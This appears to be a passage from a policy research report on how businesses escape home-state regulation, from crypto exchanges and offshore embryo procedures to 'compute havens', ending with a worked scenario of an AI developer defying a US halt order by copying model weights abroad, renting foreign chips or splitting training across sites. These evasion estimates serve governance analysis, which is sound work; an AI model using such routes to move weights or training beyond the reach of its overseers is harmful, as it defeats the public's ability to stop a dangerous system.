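Some cryptocurrency exchanges went further than the bookmakers and claimed to have no home country. An exchange that serves Americans must register with the US authorities and check its customers' identities. BitMEX, which offered heavily leveraged bets on the price of Bitcoin from 2014, belonged to a company registered in the Seychelles and had staff in Hong Kong, San Francisco and elsewhere. It said it did not accept Americans, but for years customers could open an account with little more than an email address.

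In October 2020 American prosecutors charged the three founders of the crypto exchange BitMEX and an employee with failing to run an anti-money-laundering programme. Agents arrested one founder, Samuel Reed, in Massachusetts. The other two, Arthur Hayes and Ben Delo, surrendered the following spring. All three founders pleaded guilty in 2022, and each agreed to pay $10 million. They received probation, which for Hayes included six months of home detention. The company paid $100 million in a civil settlement, and in January 2025 a court fined it another $100 million in a criminal case. Two months later President Trump pardoned the founders, the employee and the company.

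Binance, which Changpeng Zhao founded in 2017, moved from country to country. It left China when Beijing closed the exchanges there, and in 2018 Japan's regulator warned it for operating without registration. It then announced a move to Malta, whose regulator said in 2020 that it had never authorised the company. Zhao began saying that Binance had no headquarters in the traditional sense.

American officials had authority over the crypto exchange Binance because it served American customers. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said, in Blockworks' *Yellen*, that "Serving these US customers meant that Binance was a US financial institution". According to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023), Binance announced in 2019 that it would block Americans, but its staff helped the biggest American traders open new accounts in the names of offshore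 companies. Binance made more than $1.6 billion in profit from American users between August 2017 and October 2022. Its system also matched American users with customers in Iran, in trades worth over $898 million that broke US sanctions.

Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but in November 2023 he flew to Seattle and pleaded guilty, as did Binance. He probably came because a deal let the company stay in business, whereas fighting an indictment could have scared off banks and large traders in many countries. Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion and hire an independent monitor for three years, and the Treasury kept access to its records for five years. Zhao had to stay out of its management for three years from the monitor's appointment, according to Blockworks' *Here are the details of Binance and Changpeng Zhao’s plea deal*. He also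 spent four months in prison.

Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025 (PYMNTS, *Binance Sees Wave of Senior Compliance Staff Departures*, 2026), but the company's obligations continued. In April 2026 the Treasury asked Binance for records and employee interviews to investigate possible sanctions violations (Bloomberg, *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange*, 2026). In October a senior Justice Department official said the department was reviewing whether Binance had kept to the 2023 agreement. If it had not, prosecutors could revive the old charges and seek billions of dollars more (The Straits Times, *US Justice Department scrutinises Binance compliance with 2023 settlement deal*). The official did not say Binance had breached the agreement, and Binance said it was cooperating and improving its controls.

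By then Binance had chosen Abu Dhabi as its base. ADGM, the emirate's international financial centre, licensed it in December 2025, and since 5 January 2026 three companies supervised there have run the global platform (The Legal 500's *Binance's ADGM Structure* (2026)). Having a legal base also helps the company. After thieves stole $6.3 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026, it obtained an order from an Abu Dhabi court to freeze assets (Nagraj (2026), *Binance Abu Dhabi mega-injunction 'one of largest freezing orders ever made'*). A month after the theft, it also had preliminary approval for an Asian hub in Bhutan (Reuters' *Binance gets preliminary approval to establish Asia hub in Bhutan* (2026)).

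### An embryo sent to Guadalajara

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that produce its energy. They carry a little DNA of their own, which a child inherits from its mother, and faults in it can cause fatal disease. In one form of mitochondrial replacement, doctors move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg into a donor's egg whose own nuclear DNA they have removed, then fertilise that egg. The child then has DNA from three people.

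In the United States a clinic would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to try this on patients. Since December 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from spending money on accepting such applications, which amounts to a ban.

John Zhang, who ran the New Hope Fertility Center in New York, treated a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease. Their son was born on 6 April 2016, and the birth became public that September. A member of Zhang's team said they had gone to Mexico because it had "no rules". Zhang reported in an April 2017 article that the team had worked on the eggs in New York, then frozen the embryo and shipped it to the team's clinic in Guadalajara, where doctors placed it in the mother's womb.

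The legal scholars Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017), in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*, had analysed the case as if all of it had happened in Mexico and had to correct themselves. Mexico's regulations on medical research allow experiments in assisted reproduction only to treat infertility, which was not this couple's problem. But as Johnson and Bowman (2022) explain in *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, those regulations did not cover egg work in New York. Zhang's use of his New York laboratory therefore weakened Mexico's claim and gave the FDA a strong one.

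The FDA used it on 4 August 2017, sixteen months after the birth. In its letter to Zhang, the FDA (2017) treated the embryo as an unlicensed drug that he had made in New York and exported without meeting the conditions for an exemption. It also noted that, sixteen days after the birth, he had requested a meeting about a clinical trial and promised in the request not to use the technique again in the United States to support foreign procedures until the FDA authorised a trial. The agency had declined the meeting and now complained that his companies were still advertising the technique as a treatment for disease and infertility. It asked him to explain in writing how he would correct the violation.

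Johnson and Bowman found no sanction or further action by the FDA as of 2022. Even a heavy fine would have come too late to affect the treatment, because the boy was already more than a year old. Zhang had also published the method, so other clinics could learn it. The FDA could forbid him to advertise in New York or to prepare eggs there, but if a clinic did all the work abroad, there was nothing for the agency to license under American law.

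Zhang's group formed a company with a clinic in Kyiv, which offered a related technique for about $8,000 to Ukrainian women and $15,000 to foreigners. WHYY's *Clinic claims success in making babies with 3 parents' DNA* reports that the service was aimed partly at American women willing to travel. By 2022 the clinic had reported at least nine births. Its own early data from 2019 suggested that the technique did not help older women become pregnant, and the clinic advised against using it for them. An investigation by the medical news site STAT, summarised by the Center for Genetics and Society, found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely sell the technique to travellers.

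An essay from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center says a home country can do "very little" about such treatment unless it extends its prohibitions to acts abroad. The essay argues that international law permits such extensions and that they are sometimes justified. The United States already applies its laws to Americans who travel abroad to abuse children. Punishing a woman who went to Kyiv to have a baby would be harder to justify, and *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility* (Macintosh, 2026) argues that the existing ban already harms patients and children.

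### What the home state could still hold

| Industry | Customers at home | Banks at home | People within reach | Time offshore | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar deposits | Few; mostly foreign depositors and borrowers | Essential to payments, but Washington rarely used this | Executives of American banks | About 30 years under the ceilings | Washington dropped the ceilings; London kept much of the market |
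| Online gambling | Most of the revenue for several big companies | Essential; the companies disguised payments | Those who travelled or came home | About 15 years | Largest companies left the US market; states later licensed the business |
| BitMEX and Binance | The most valuable traders | Important | Most founders eventually surrendered | About six years each | Guilty pleas, fines and monitors, then pardons |
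| Mitochondrial replacement | Some, who could travel | Little used | Zhang, throughout | Continuing | Clinics abroad still sell it |

American customers were the United States' strongest source of leverage over the gambling companies and crypto exchanges, and it used that leverage mainly to stop or regulate their business with Americans. PokerStars kept serving players in other countries with the prosecutors' consent, which was enough for a law meant to protect American players. A halt order against a dangerous AI model would fail if the project could continue abroad. The government would also lack this leverage if the project had no customers at home, either because the model was still being trained or because a foreign government funded the work.

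Banks mattered because the poker companies had to collect small sums from a very large number of Americans. The companies did this by deception for more than four years, but each account their processors opened gave another American bank a chance to notice. An AI project with one rich backer would need only a few large transfers, so its banks would have far fewer chances to notice.

Executives gave governments their least predictable leverage. Carruthers was arrested because he changed planes in Dallas, while Scheinberg stayed out of American courts for almost nine years after his indictment. Zhang was based in Manhattan, where officials could have found him any day, but they sent him a letter. Having a director within reach does little good if the law provides no serious penalty or nobody wants to impose one.

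All these methods were slow, which mattered less for businesses that had to keep operating to earn money. Binance still needed its American traders in its sixth year, so the government could wait. Zhang needed only one successful embryo transfer. A developer trying to finish a training run would be in much the same position, except that it could keep using the trained model.

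## Places that offer shelter: Sealand, data embassies and satellites

The gambling companies and the fertility clinic mostly needed a country with looser rules. An AI developer under a halt order also needs a host that will withstand any pressure from the developer's home state to stop the project. A compute haven would be a place where an AI project could run large computing facilities free of another state's restrictions. No country is known to have sheltered a frontier developer from the developer's home government in this way.

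### What a haven would have to supply

The table takes a training site of 100 megawatts as its example.

| Need | What that means at 100 megawatts | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Constant supply, day and night | The host, or a neighbour that sells it power |
| Buildings and cooling | Usually more than a year of construction | The host, lenders and contractors |
| Chips and replacements | About 75,000 H100s, and spares as they fail | The United States, and Taiwan, where the main factories are |
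| Network links | Very fast links between the chips; an ordinary fibre connection to the outside | States where the cables land |
| Legal protection | A recognised government whose law permits the project | The host's own government and courts |
| Will to resist | Income and security that do not depend on the home state | The home state, through sanctions or threats |

The outside connection can be modest, because engineers can carry training data in their luggage and a model's written answers use little bandwidth. A host could also go without new chips for a while, but it needs political will from the first day.

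### HavenCo

In 2000 HavenCo, a company founded by American entrepreneurs, opened a data centre on a wartime anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea, seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand. A British court acquitted him of firearms charges in 1968 because the platform stood outside British waters. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) reconstructs the company's history from its documents, its founders' later accounts and British government files.

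Two of the founders, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, wanted to host data that other countries' courts might ban or seize. They had given up on the Caribbean island of Anguilla, where gambling and pornography were illegal and a court could close a company. On Sealand they promised armed guards, network links to several countries in case Britain cut one, and server rooms full of nitrogen, so that an intruder would need scuba gear. If attackers got in, staff would switch off the machines, perhaps destroy them, and refund the customers. The founders forecast revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year. As a fallback, they would accept British law and run an ordinary hosting business.

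Little of this existed. The nitrogen was a myth, and the server rooms were never full. The cable to England was late, and its service provider then went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, causing a two-month outage. The satellite link that HavenCo used instead carried 128 kilobits a second, about as much as a good home connection at the time. At that speed, sending a file the size of DeepSeek's V3 weights, roughly 700 gigabytes, would take about 500 days.

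HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites, and its income covered only its immediate cash costs. In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur proposed streaming films from Sealand, using DVDs he had bought legally. The Bates family refused, fearing that the United States would urge Britain to put pressure on Sealand. That November the family agreed to take over HavenCo and pay its debts. Lackey says they broke the agreement within days, shut him out and kept his computers. Roy's son Michael disputes this and says that he too put a lot of money and effort into the company for almost nothing. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

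No government seems to have raided HavenCo or ordered it to close. The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu told its story as a victory for governments, which could act through banks and other intermediaries. Grimmelmann finds that account incomplete and argues that HavenCo "failed not from too much law, but too little". Sealand had no independent court that could hold the family to its promises, and HavenCo had rejected the authority of countries that had such courts. In its business plan, HavenCo had called a breach of contract by Sealand "unlikely".

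HavenCo's commercial failure is weak evidence about AI, since a frontier developer would bring its own money and might already have millions of users. HavenCo's trouble with its host, Sealand, is more relevant, because a developer that escapes its home courts has to rely on its host's promises. A host would also have much more to gain by seizing a frontier model than by seizing ten gambling sites.

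Sealand was also a poor choice of protector. Neither Britain nor the United States recognised it, and Britain had extended its territorial waters in 1987 to include the platform. Other attempts to found a country on a reef or platform also failed. Italy blew up one of them, the Republic of Rose Island, in 1969. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V* (2011) contrasts Sealand with Kinakuta, a fictional sultanate in Neal Stephenson's novel *Cryptonomicon*, whose oil wealth lets it stand up to other countries.

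### Countries that want data centres

Real governments compete for data centres with tax relief, cheap power and faster permits. India's budget of February 2026 offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell abroad from Indian data centres. France named 35 sites for AI data centres in February 2025 and has surplus nuclear power. Governments can withdraw such offers. Sweden cut its electricity tax for data centres by 97% in 2017 and withdrew the cut in 2023.

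These incentives make a site cheaper, but they do not stop a host from cooperating with a foreign government. They may even encourage it to cooperate, because hosts most want large American cloud companies as tenants, and those companies would not want a host that is in a sanctions dispute with the United States.

A data embassy sounds closer to a shelter. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* defines it as a data centre in one country under the legal control of another party, usually a foreign state. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement. According to Al Tamimi's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Estonia had suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007 and wanted copies of essential government records that would survive another.

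Bahrain extended the idea to private customers in 2018, for commercial reasons. Under its decree on cloud services for foreign parties, a foreign customer's home law can govern data the customer stores in Bahrain. Mogielnicki (2020) describes Bahrain as a small country "with big digital growth ambitions" and the decree as a legal framework for hosting foreign content.

Saudi Arabia's regulator published a more ambitious draft, the Global AI Hub Law, on 14 April 2025. The draft would create three types of hub, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). A foreign government would be the sole operator of a private hub (DGA Group, *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law*, 2025). A company could run an extended hub under an agreement with a foreign government, and a virtual hub would serve customers whose data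 stayed under a designated foreign state's law. The draft was still under review in June 2026, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026).

The Saudi law would leave a developer fleeing its own government exposed to that government. Bird & Bird's *KSA* says data hosted under the law would be "subject to the laws of the country of origin". If an American developer stored its weights in a hub under American law, an American order could cover them there, and Saudi Arabia would have given up much of its ground for objecting. A developer could instead try moving its headquarters to a third country that allowed the training, then choosing a hub under that country's law, but its protection would then come mainly from the third country.

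The Saudi draft may have been meant to reassure Washington. Computer Weekly reported that analysts and industry insiders expected it to help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted American chips. That would make sense only if American officials trusted that US law would still apply to the chips abroad.

### Invitations to Anthropic

In 2026 several European politicians tried to attract Anthropic during its disputes with the Trump administration. In March, after the Pentagon cancelled its contract with the company, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, invited Amodei to discuss making the city a more important base, according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. In April British officials were preparing proposals that ranged from a bigger London office to a second stock market listing there, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. Anthropic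 already had about 200 employees in Britain. Under either proposal it would have remained an American company, just as exposed to orders from Washington.

Britain asked for an exemption from the June export order, and Washington's answer was "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, called for cooperation and said that Europe was not a security risk, according to *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (News.at, 2026).

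Austria went further at the end of the month. Its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to Virkkunen proposing "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, market access and capital, but did not explain how the move could happen and admitted that people would doubt it, according to Telegraph India's *Austria calls on European Union to host Anthropic amid US restrictions*. Anthropic did not immediately comment. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* called the idea unrealistic because the company was deeply patriotic and Trump was likely to retaliate, but said American developers' need for European revenue gave Europe a little leverage.

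An opinion piece in CounterPunch, an American political magazine, made the most direct call to leave. It urged AI companies to move their headquarters and operations to countries that would promise not to interfere in return for investment and a reasonable tax rate, but it did not name any such country.

None of the governments publicly offered to defend Anthropic against an American order. Even if Anthropic had accepted Pröll's invitation, it would have needed a licence under the June letter to send the two models to Europe. The Europeans also wanted the company largely because Washington had cut them off from its best models. They might be less welcoming to a developer stopped by its own government because its model endangered everyone.

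### Data centres in orbit

The CounterPunch essay also suggested moving AI computing into space, perhaps decades from now. Small tests have already begun. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and says it was the first to train an AI model in space. Google sent its own AI chips into orbit in October 2026, according to Formosa Deportiva's *SpaceX launches Google AI chips into orbit*.

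SpaceX has much larger plans. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radio links, authorised the company to launch up to one million data centre satellites. Elon Musk has promised a first launch in the last quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*. *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) reports that Nvidia has redesigned its Vera Rubin computing platform for use in space.

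*One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, from the investment site Live Trading News, calls SpaceX's satellite plan "almost entirely unbuilt". It reports an average of 175 kilowatts of computing per satellite, so a 100-megawatt training run would need about 570 of them. SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch the first satellite and until November 2040 to launch all the planned satellites.

Training one large model across satellites would be difficult. The laser links Starcloud has ordered carry up to 25 gigabits a second, while each H100 in a large training cluster typically has a 400-gigabit connection. Companies plan to fly satellites close together to use faster links. They also have to protect the chips from radiation and get rid of their heat, and no technician can replace a failed chip.

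Satellites are also subject to national law. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over it in space. Article VI makes states responsible for their companies' activities there and requires them to authorise and supervise those activities. The United States could therefore apply a halt order to a satellite on its registry much as it could to a data centre in Texas, although it would need the operator to send the command to stop.

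A developer could look for a more permissive registry, as shipowners do. But under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a state that launches a satellite, pays for the launch or provides the territory or facility can register it. The developer would also need a rocket, and the Federal Aviation Administration licenses all commercial launches from American soil, and launches by American companies anywhere. It can refuse a payload that threatens national security or foreign policy. American export rules also treat some transfers of a satellite's registration or ownership to foreigners as exports.

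In late 2017 the FCC refused to let Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, launch four tiny satellites, because it worried that radar could not track them reliably. Swarm launched them anyway, on an Indian rocket, in January 2018. The FCC could not bring them back, but Swarm needed its permission for later satellites and agreed to pay a $900,000 penalty. A developer that wanted to finish only one training run might readily accept a fine of that size.

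### Who could really run a haven?

China comes closest to meeting every need in the table. It has the electricity and the construction industry, Huawei can probably make enough AI chips to fill a large site, and a 2026 decree lets Chinese officials forbid companies to carry out foreign orders. Investor Xiaoyin Qu, cited in The Decoder, warns that China could dominate both AI models and chips if developers increasingly adapt Chinese models to Huawei hardware.

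But an American developer would have to accept Beijing's terms. The Chinese government kept Manus's founders in the country when it wanted a deal reversed, and it could just as easily keep a visiting developer's engineers there or demand a copy of its model weights. The developer would escape an American halt order but give another government at least as much control over its work.

A smaller state could try to shelter a project by combining its own money with a large power's protection. It would need many chips already installed, and perhaps a promise of Huawei replacements if the United States cut off the supply of Nvidia chips. The UAE has the money, but American companies are due to operate most of the chips at its new campus, and it relies on the United States for defence. Malaysia and Singapore have the data centres but depend on American chips and trade.

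A government that wanted a powerful model badly enough might offer a haven, accept sanctions for a few months and keep the model. But a country rich enough to power and equip a frontier site usually has banks, airlines and exporters that sanctions would hurt, and a country with little to lose can rarely build the site. The host would also be close to whatever danger had worried the home state.

A haven that sells protection to any developer therefore seems unlikely. It is much easier to imagine a government adopting one project as its own, funding it and guarding the site. The home state would then have to bargain with that government, because threatening the developer would achieve little.

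## How long a frontier project would need to move: a worked scenario

Even a government that adopted a foreign AI project as its own would have to wait for results, perhaps for a few weeks or for several years, depending on whether it wanted to use a finished model, complete a half-trained one, or keep building better ones.

Suppose an American developer is 45 days into a planned 90-day training run on 100,000 H100 chips in Texas when the US government orders it to stop training and forbids it to send any model abroad. The developer's leaders decide to defy the order and continue in another country. They would risk prison, but the estimates below start with how long the move itself would take.

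The run is hypothetical, but its size is realistic, since xAI put 100,000 H100s into its first Colossus cluster in 2024. At 40% of their rated speed, a common rate for large runs, that many chips would perform about 3 × 10^26 calculations in 90 days, roughly a hundred times as many as DeepSeek needed to train V3. The unfinished half of the run would take 45 days on 100,000 chips, or 4.5 million chip-days.

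### Copying the model

In this scenario, the half-trained model and the developer's last finished model each have 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model's weights. At 2 bytes per parameter, each model's weights take up 4 terabytes, or 32 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary for a data centre, would send one model's weights abroad in 3,200 seconds, or about 53 minutes.

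To resume training, engineers also need the running averages that the training method keeps for every parameter, usually in a more precise format. The full training state might take up 12 bytes per parameter, or 24 terabytes, and would take a little over five hours to send. The 80 terabytes of training data that Chinese engineers carried to Malaysia in 2025 would take about 18 hours on the same connection, so the whole transfer could be finished in about a day.

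### Where the world's AI chips are

Finding enough chips would take much longer. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for everyone else. The American share is still growing. The United States received about 78% of the capacity added worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures reported by the Indian news site ABP Live.

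Other estimates of the American share are lower. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it at half of global computing power in 2025 and predicted 80% by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*. His 2025 figure is close to Synergy's estimate of 54%, which covers computing capacity in general. Epoch counts only AI chips, so its estimate is the better guide here.

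The world's total AI compute is also uncertain. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that Epoch counted more than 60 very large AI data centres, finished or under construction, in July 2026. Together they have the power of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of all AI compute in use, which implies a world total of about 44 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million and says the total has grown 3.3-fold each year. If that figure describes the end of 2025, six months of growth at that rate would bring it to 31 million.

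### Renting machines abroad

Nobody seems to publish how many AI chips are idle outside the United States, so the table works down from the world total. It leaves out China because the developer might not accept China's terms. It then uses Richardson and colleagues' finding that American companies operate 56% of foreign AI data centre projects by value, which leaves at most 44% for other operators.

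| H100-equivalents | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| World AI compute, mid-2026 | 44 million | 31 million |
| Outside the United States and China (18%) | 8.0 million | 5.6 million |
| Without an American operator (44%) | 3.5 million | 2.5 million |
| After subtracting chips that Chinese companies rent (1.2 million) | 2.3 million | 1.3 million |
| Free, if 5% are idle | 115,000 | 65,000 |

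The figure for Chinese renters comes from ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which describes its numbers as illustrative, and the 5% is an assumption. The result is good enough to show the scale, which is tens of thousands of chips rather than millions, spread over many sites and several types of chip.

A developer with cash could do better by paying other customers to give up their contracts. Most of those customers are not frontier laboratories, since Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably goes to other uses.

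The November 2026 rule against renting to Chinese companies could also help an American developer that fled abroad, by emptying some data centres. ChinaTalk reports that about 94% of the capacity Epoch tracks at foreign sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. If BIS refuses licences for those tenants, their landlords will want new tenants by February 2027. A tenth of the 1.2 million chips would be 120,000. Oracle has already freed a large block by cancelling a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, after American officials raised concerns. But an American company that dropped Tencent because of those concerns would hardly rent the same chips to a developer defying a halt order.

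Even with a contract, engineers need time to install their software and test the machines. xAI said that training on its first cluster began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Four to eight weeks is a reasonable allowance for a developer working in an unfamiliar building on someone else's machines. The rest depends on how many chips it finds:

| Chips rented | Days to finish the run | Total with four to eight weeks of preparation |
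|---:|---:|---|
| 100,000 | 45 | 73 to 101 days |
| 50,000 | 90 | 118 to 146 days |
| 20,000 | 225 | 253 to 281 days |

The middle case is about as long as Beijing took to forbid the sale of Manus. It is a little shorter than the six months Bitcoin mining took to recover from China's ban, but miners could restart one machine at a time.

### Taking the chips along

The developer could try to move its own chips instead, but it may not have any. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Anthropic, for example, relies heavily on two data centres it built with Amazon. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates that these centres held about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in January 2026. Anthropic could not take those chips abroad without Amazon's help.

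Freight would be the easy part for a developer that did own 100,000 H100s. The chips fill 12,500 servers of about 130 kilograms each, for a total of 1,625 tonnes, which a Boeing 747 freighter could carry in about 15 flights. Newer hardware is more compact, and about 410 of Nvidia's GB300 racks have the same processing performance on BIS's measure.

A halt order would probably come with a ban on exporting the chips. The November rule let shipments already on their way continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, according to WilmerHale. That exemption is sensible in an ordinary trade rule, but if officials copied it into a halt order, the developer could use the 30 days to land its chips in the host state.

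The chips would then need a building with cooling, a very fast internal network and about 130 megawatts of power. A finished site of that size without chips in it is rare, because its owner loses money every day it is idle.

### Building a new site

xAI holds the record for fast construction. It says it built Colossus in Memphis in 122 days, but it started with an empty factory, used gas turbines for much of the early power and had Nvidia's full support. Other large projects have taken longer. Builders started on the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, and OpenAI said about 13 months later that it had begun running early training work there. In Abu Dhabi, 15 months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, workers were still installing equipment in the first two buildings.

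Getting electricity usually takes longest. Phillips-Robins, in *The Compute Coalition*, found that how long a data centre waits for electricity affects its value more than energy prices or tax incentives do. A year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. A friendly government could move the project to the front of the queue for a grid connection, but it could not quickly build a power station.

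A single 130-megawatt site would also be far too small for a developer that wanted to remain at the frontier, because the developer would need chips for experiments and customers as well as for the main training run. OpenAI's data centres have the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, and ChinaTalk puts Anthropic's total at the end of 2025 at roughly 1.2 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026. At that rate, 1.2 million would need about 0.8 gigawatts, which would cost $32 billion at J.P. Morgan's estimate of $40 million per megawatt.

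Few places outside the United States have room for this. Of the 20 largest markets for hyperscale data centres, 15 are American and one, Dublin, is in Europe, according to TechRadar's *Northern Virginia still leads global data center capacity*. Building 0.8 gigawatts in a new country in two years would be fast. Meanwhile, the largest data centres would keep growing. The computing power of the largest single one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and if that continues it will grow about elevenfold in two years.

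### Staff and visas

Finishing one run takes a fairly small team. DeepSeek's report on V3 lists about 200 contributors, so a similar number could probably restart the Texan run. They could fly to London or Oslo the next day, but they would need permission to work. Britain usually decides skilled-worker applications from abroad within three weeks. Citizens of EU countries can start work in Norway immediately. A host government that wanted the project would presumably speed up the remaining work permits.

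Running a frontier company takes thousands of people, including sales staff, lawyers and the engineers who maintain the service. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025, but it had only about a hundred employees. Many people at an American developer would refuse to go, especially if the government told them that helping was a crime.

### Three outcomes

| Outcome | What it needs abroad | Time | What the home state could still do |
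|---|---|---|---|
| Run the existing model | 4 terabytes of weights; about 64 H100s for each running copy; a handful of engineers | About an hour to copy; one to four weeks to rent machines and start | Prosecute directors; order American cloud companies and banks to stop; close the American market; ask the host to seize the copy |
| Finish the run on rented machines | 24 terabytes of training state; at least 20,000 H100-equivalents; about 200 staff | Two and a half to nine months, if the chips can be found | All of the above; threaten the landlord's chip supply; forbid citizens to work on the project |
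| Rebuild a frontier developer | 1.2 million H100-equivalents; 0.8 gigawatts; $32 billion; thousands of staff | Two years or more, with the frontier about eleven times further on | All of the above; refuse new chips and spare parts; press TSMC and other suppliers; cut off dollar finance |

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 50 chips. Eight servers with eight chips each provide 64, which leaves some working memory.

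A friendly host would have time to interrupt the resumed run if it wanted to, since Norway took about seven weeks to block the Bergen engine sale in 2021. It would probably act too late to stop the developer from running a finished model there for a while. The home state's power over suppliers works slowly and mostly hinders rebuilding. In November 2026 members of the House disclosed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for licences for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centres in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk reports that BIS returned the applications without acting on them. American officials could likewise keep a relocated developer from growing by never acting on its suppliers' licence applications.

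### Training across several sites

The developer would need fewer chips in any one building if it could spread the run over several countries. Slow links between sites would normally leave the chips waiting for each other's results. Researchers have got round this by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging a summary of its changes with the others. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reviews this work. Google researchers published an early version, called DiLoCo, in 2023. A 2026 version can continue when some hardware fails and mix different types of chip in one run.

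The sites lose some efficiency because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the loss grows with the number of sites. In 2025 Epoch's Jaime Sevilla and a colleague examined the opposite case, in which developers who have run out of local power link a few very large sites with excellent connections. They concluded that 23 large data centres could train one model over 4,800 kilometres of fibre, using 10 gigawatts in total. Nobody seems to have trained a frontier model over ordinary internet links between small sites. Covenant-72B, the recent model that Rahman uses to check the method, has 72 billion parameters, about one twenty-eighth of the size assumed here.

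Splitting the run would help a developer in a hurry find capacity to rent, because three blocks of 20,000 chips in Norway, Malaysia and Brazil are more likely to be available than one block of 60,000. It would also partly protect the project if one host changed its mind, since the remaining sites could continue from the last exchange. Rahman cites a 2025 study by Kryś and colleagues that lists this resilience as a danger because it makes a dangerous model harder to shut down.

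But each additional country adds a government, a landlord and a power company that can stop part of the work. The home state would need only one cooperative host to slow the run, and that host's records would reveal a good deal about the rest of the project. Arranging sites under three legal systems would also take longer than arranging them under one. For a developer that needs tens of thousands of chips within weeks, two or three sites in friendly countries might save time, but dozens would probably add more delay than they avoided.

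Small sites matter more to a government trying to enforce a limit on training than to one chasing a single company. Rahman finds that a well-funded developer could in principle exceed the limits in existing and proposed laws by using many separate clusters, each too small to have to register. This applies even to the strict threshold of 16 H100s in the draft treaty from MIRI, where Rahman works. Rahman recommends registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed, tracking chips, examining accounts and protecting whistleblowers.

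### "Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US"

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay by the Californian AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the fullest case that an American developer could not escape US control by moving abroad. It argues that a company would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it to be entirely free of American power, since the government could still reach it if it rented computing from Amazon or Microsoft.

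According to Redwood Research, the president could block each of these without a new law. Moving controlled chips out of the country is an export even if nobody sells them, and the executive branch can change the export rules at any time. IEEPA, the emergency law behind most sanctions, would let the president freeze funds and forbid transactions with any foreign party, and a move abroad would almost certainly involve such transactions. Violating the export rules or IEEPA can lead to prison. Nationalising the company would probably need Congress's approval.

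The company could not do this quietly. Hundreds or thousands of staff would have to know. A frontier company would need millions of chips, and smugglers usually move them in batches of a few thousand. Any American bank, cloud company or shipper that helped would also be breaking the law. Redwood Research thinks that if the leaders left with only their private money and knowledge, they would lose their competitive position unless they were already far ahead. They would have few chips and no access to banks that do business in the United States, and what employees remember would probably not be enough to compete.

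Redwood Research also expects the government to use these powers. It compares the departure of a frontier company to Lockheed Martin, the American weapons maker, announcing a move to Canada. The public and the national security agencies would be alarmed, and the president would fear that other companies might follow. Redwood Research therefore concludes that a developer's threat to leave should not deter lawmakers from regulating it.

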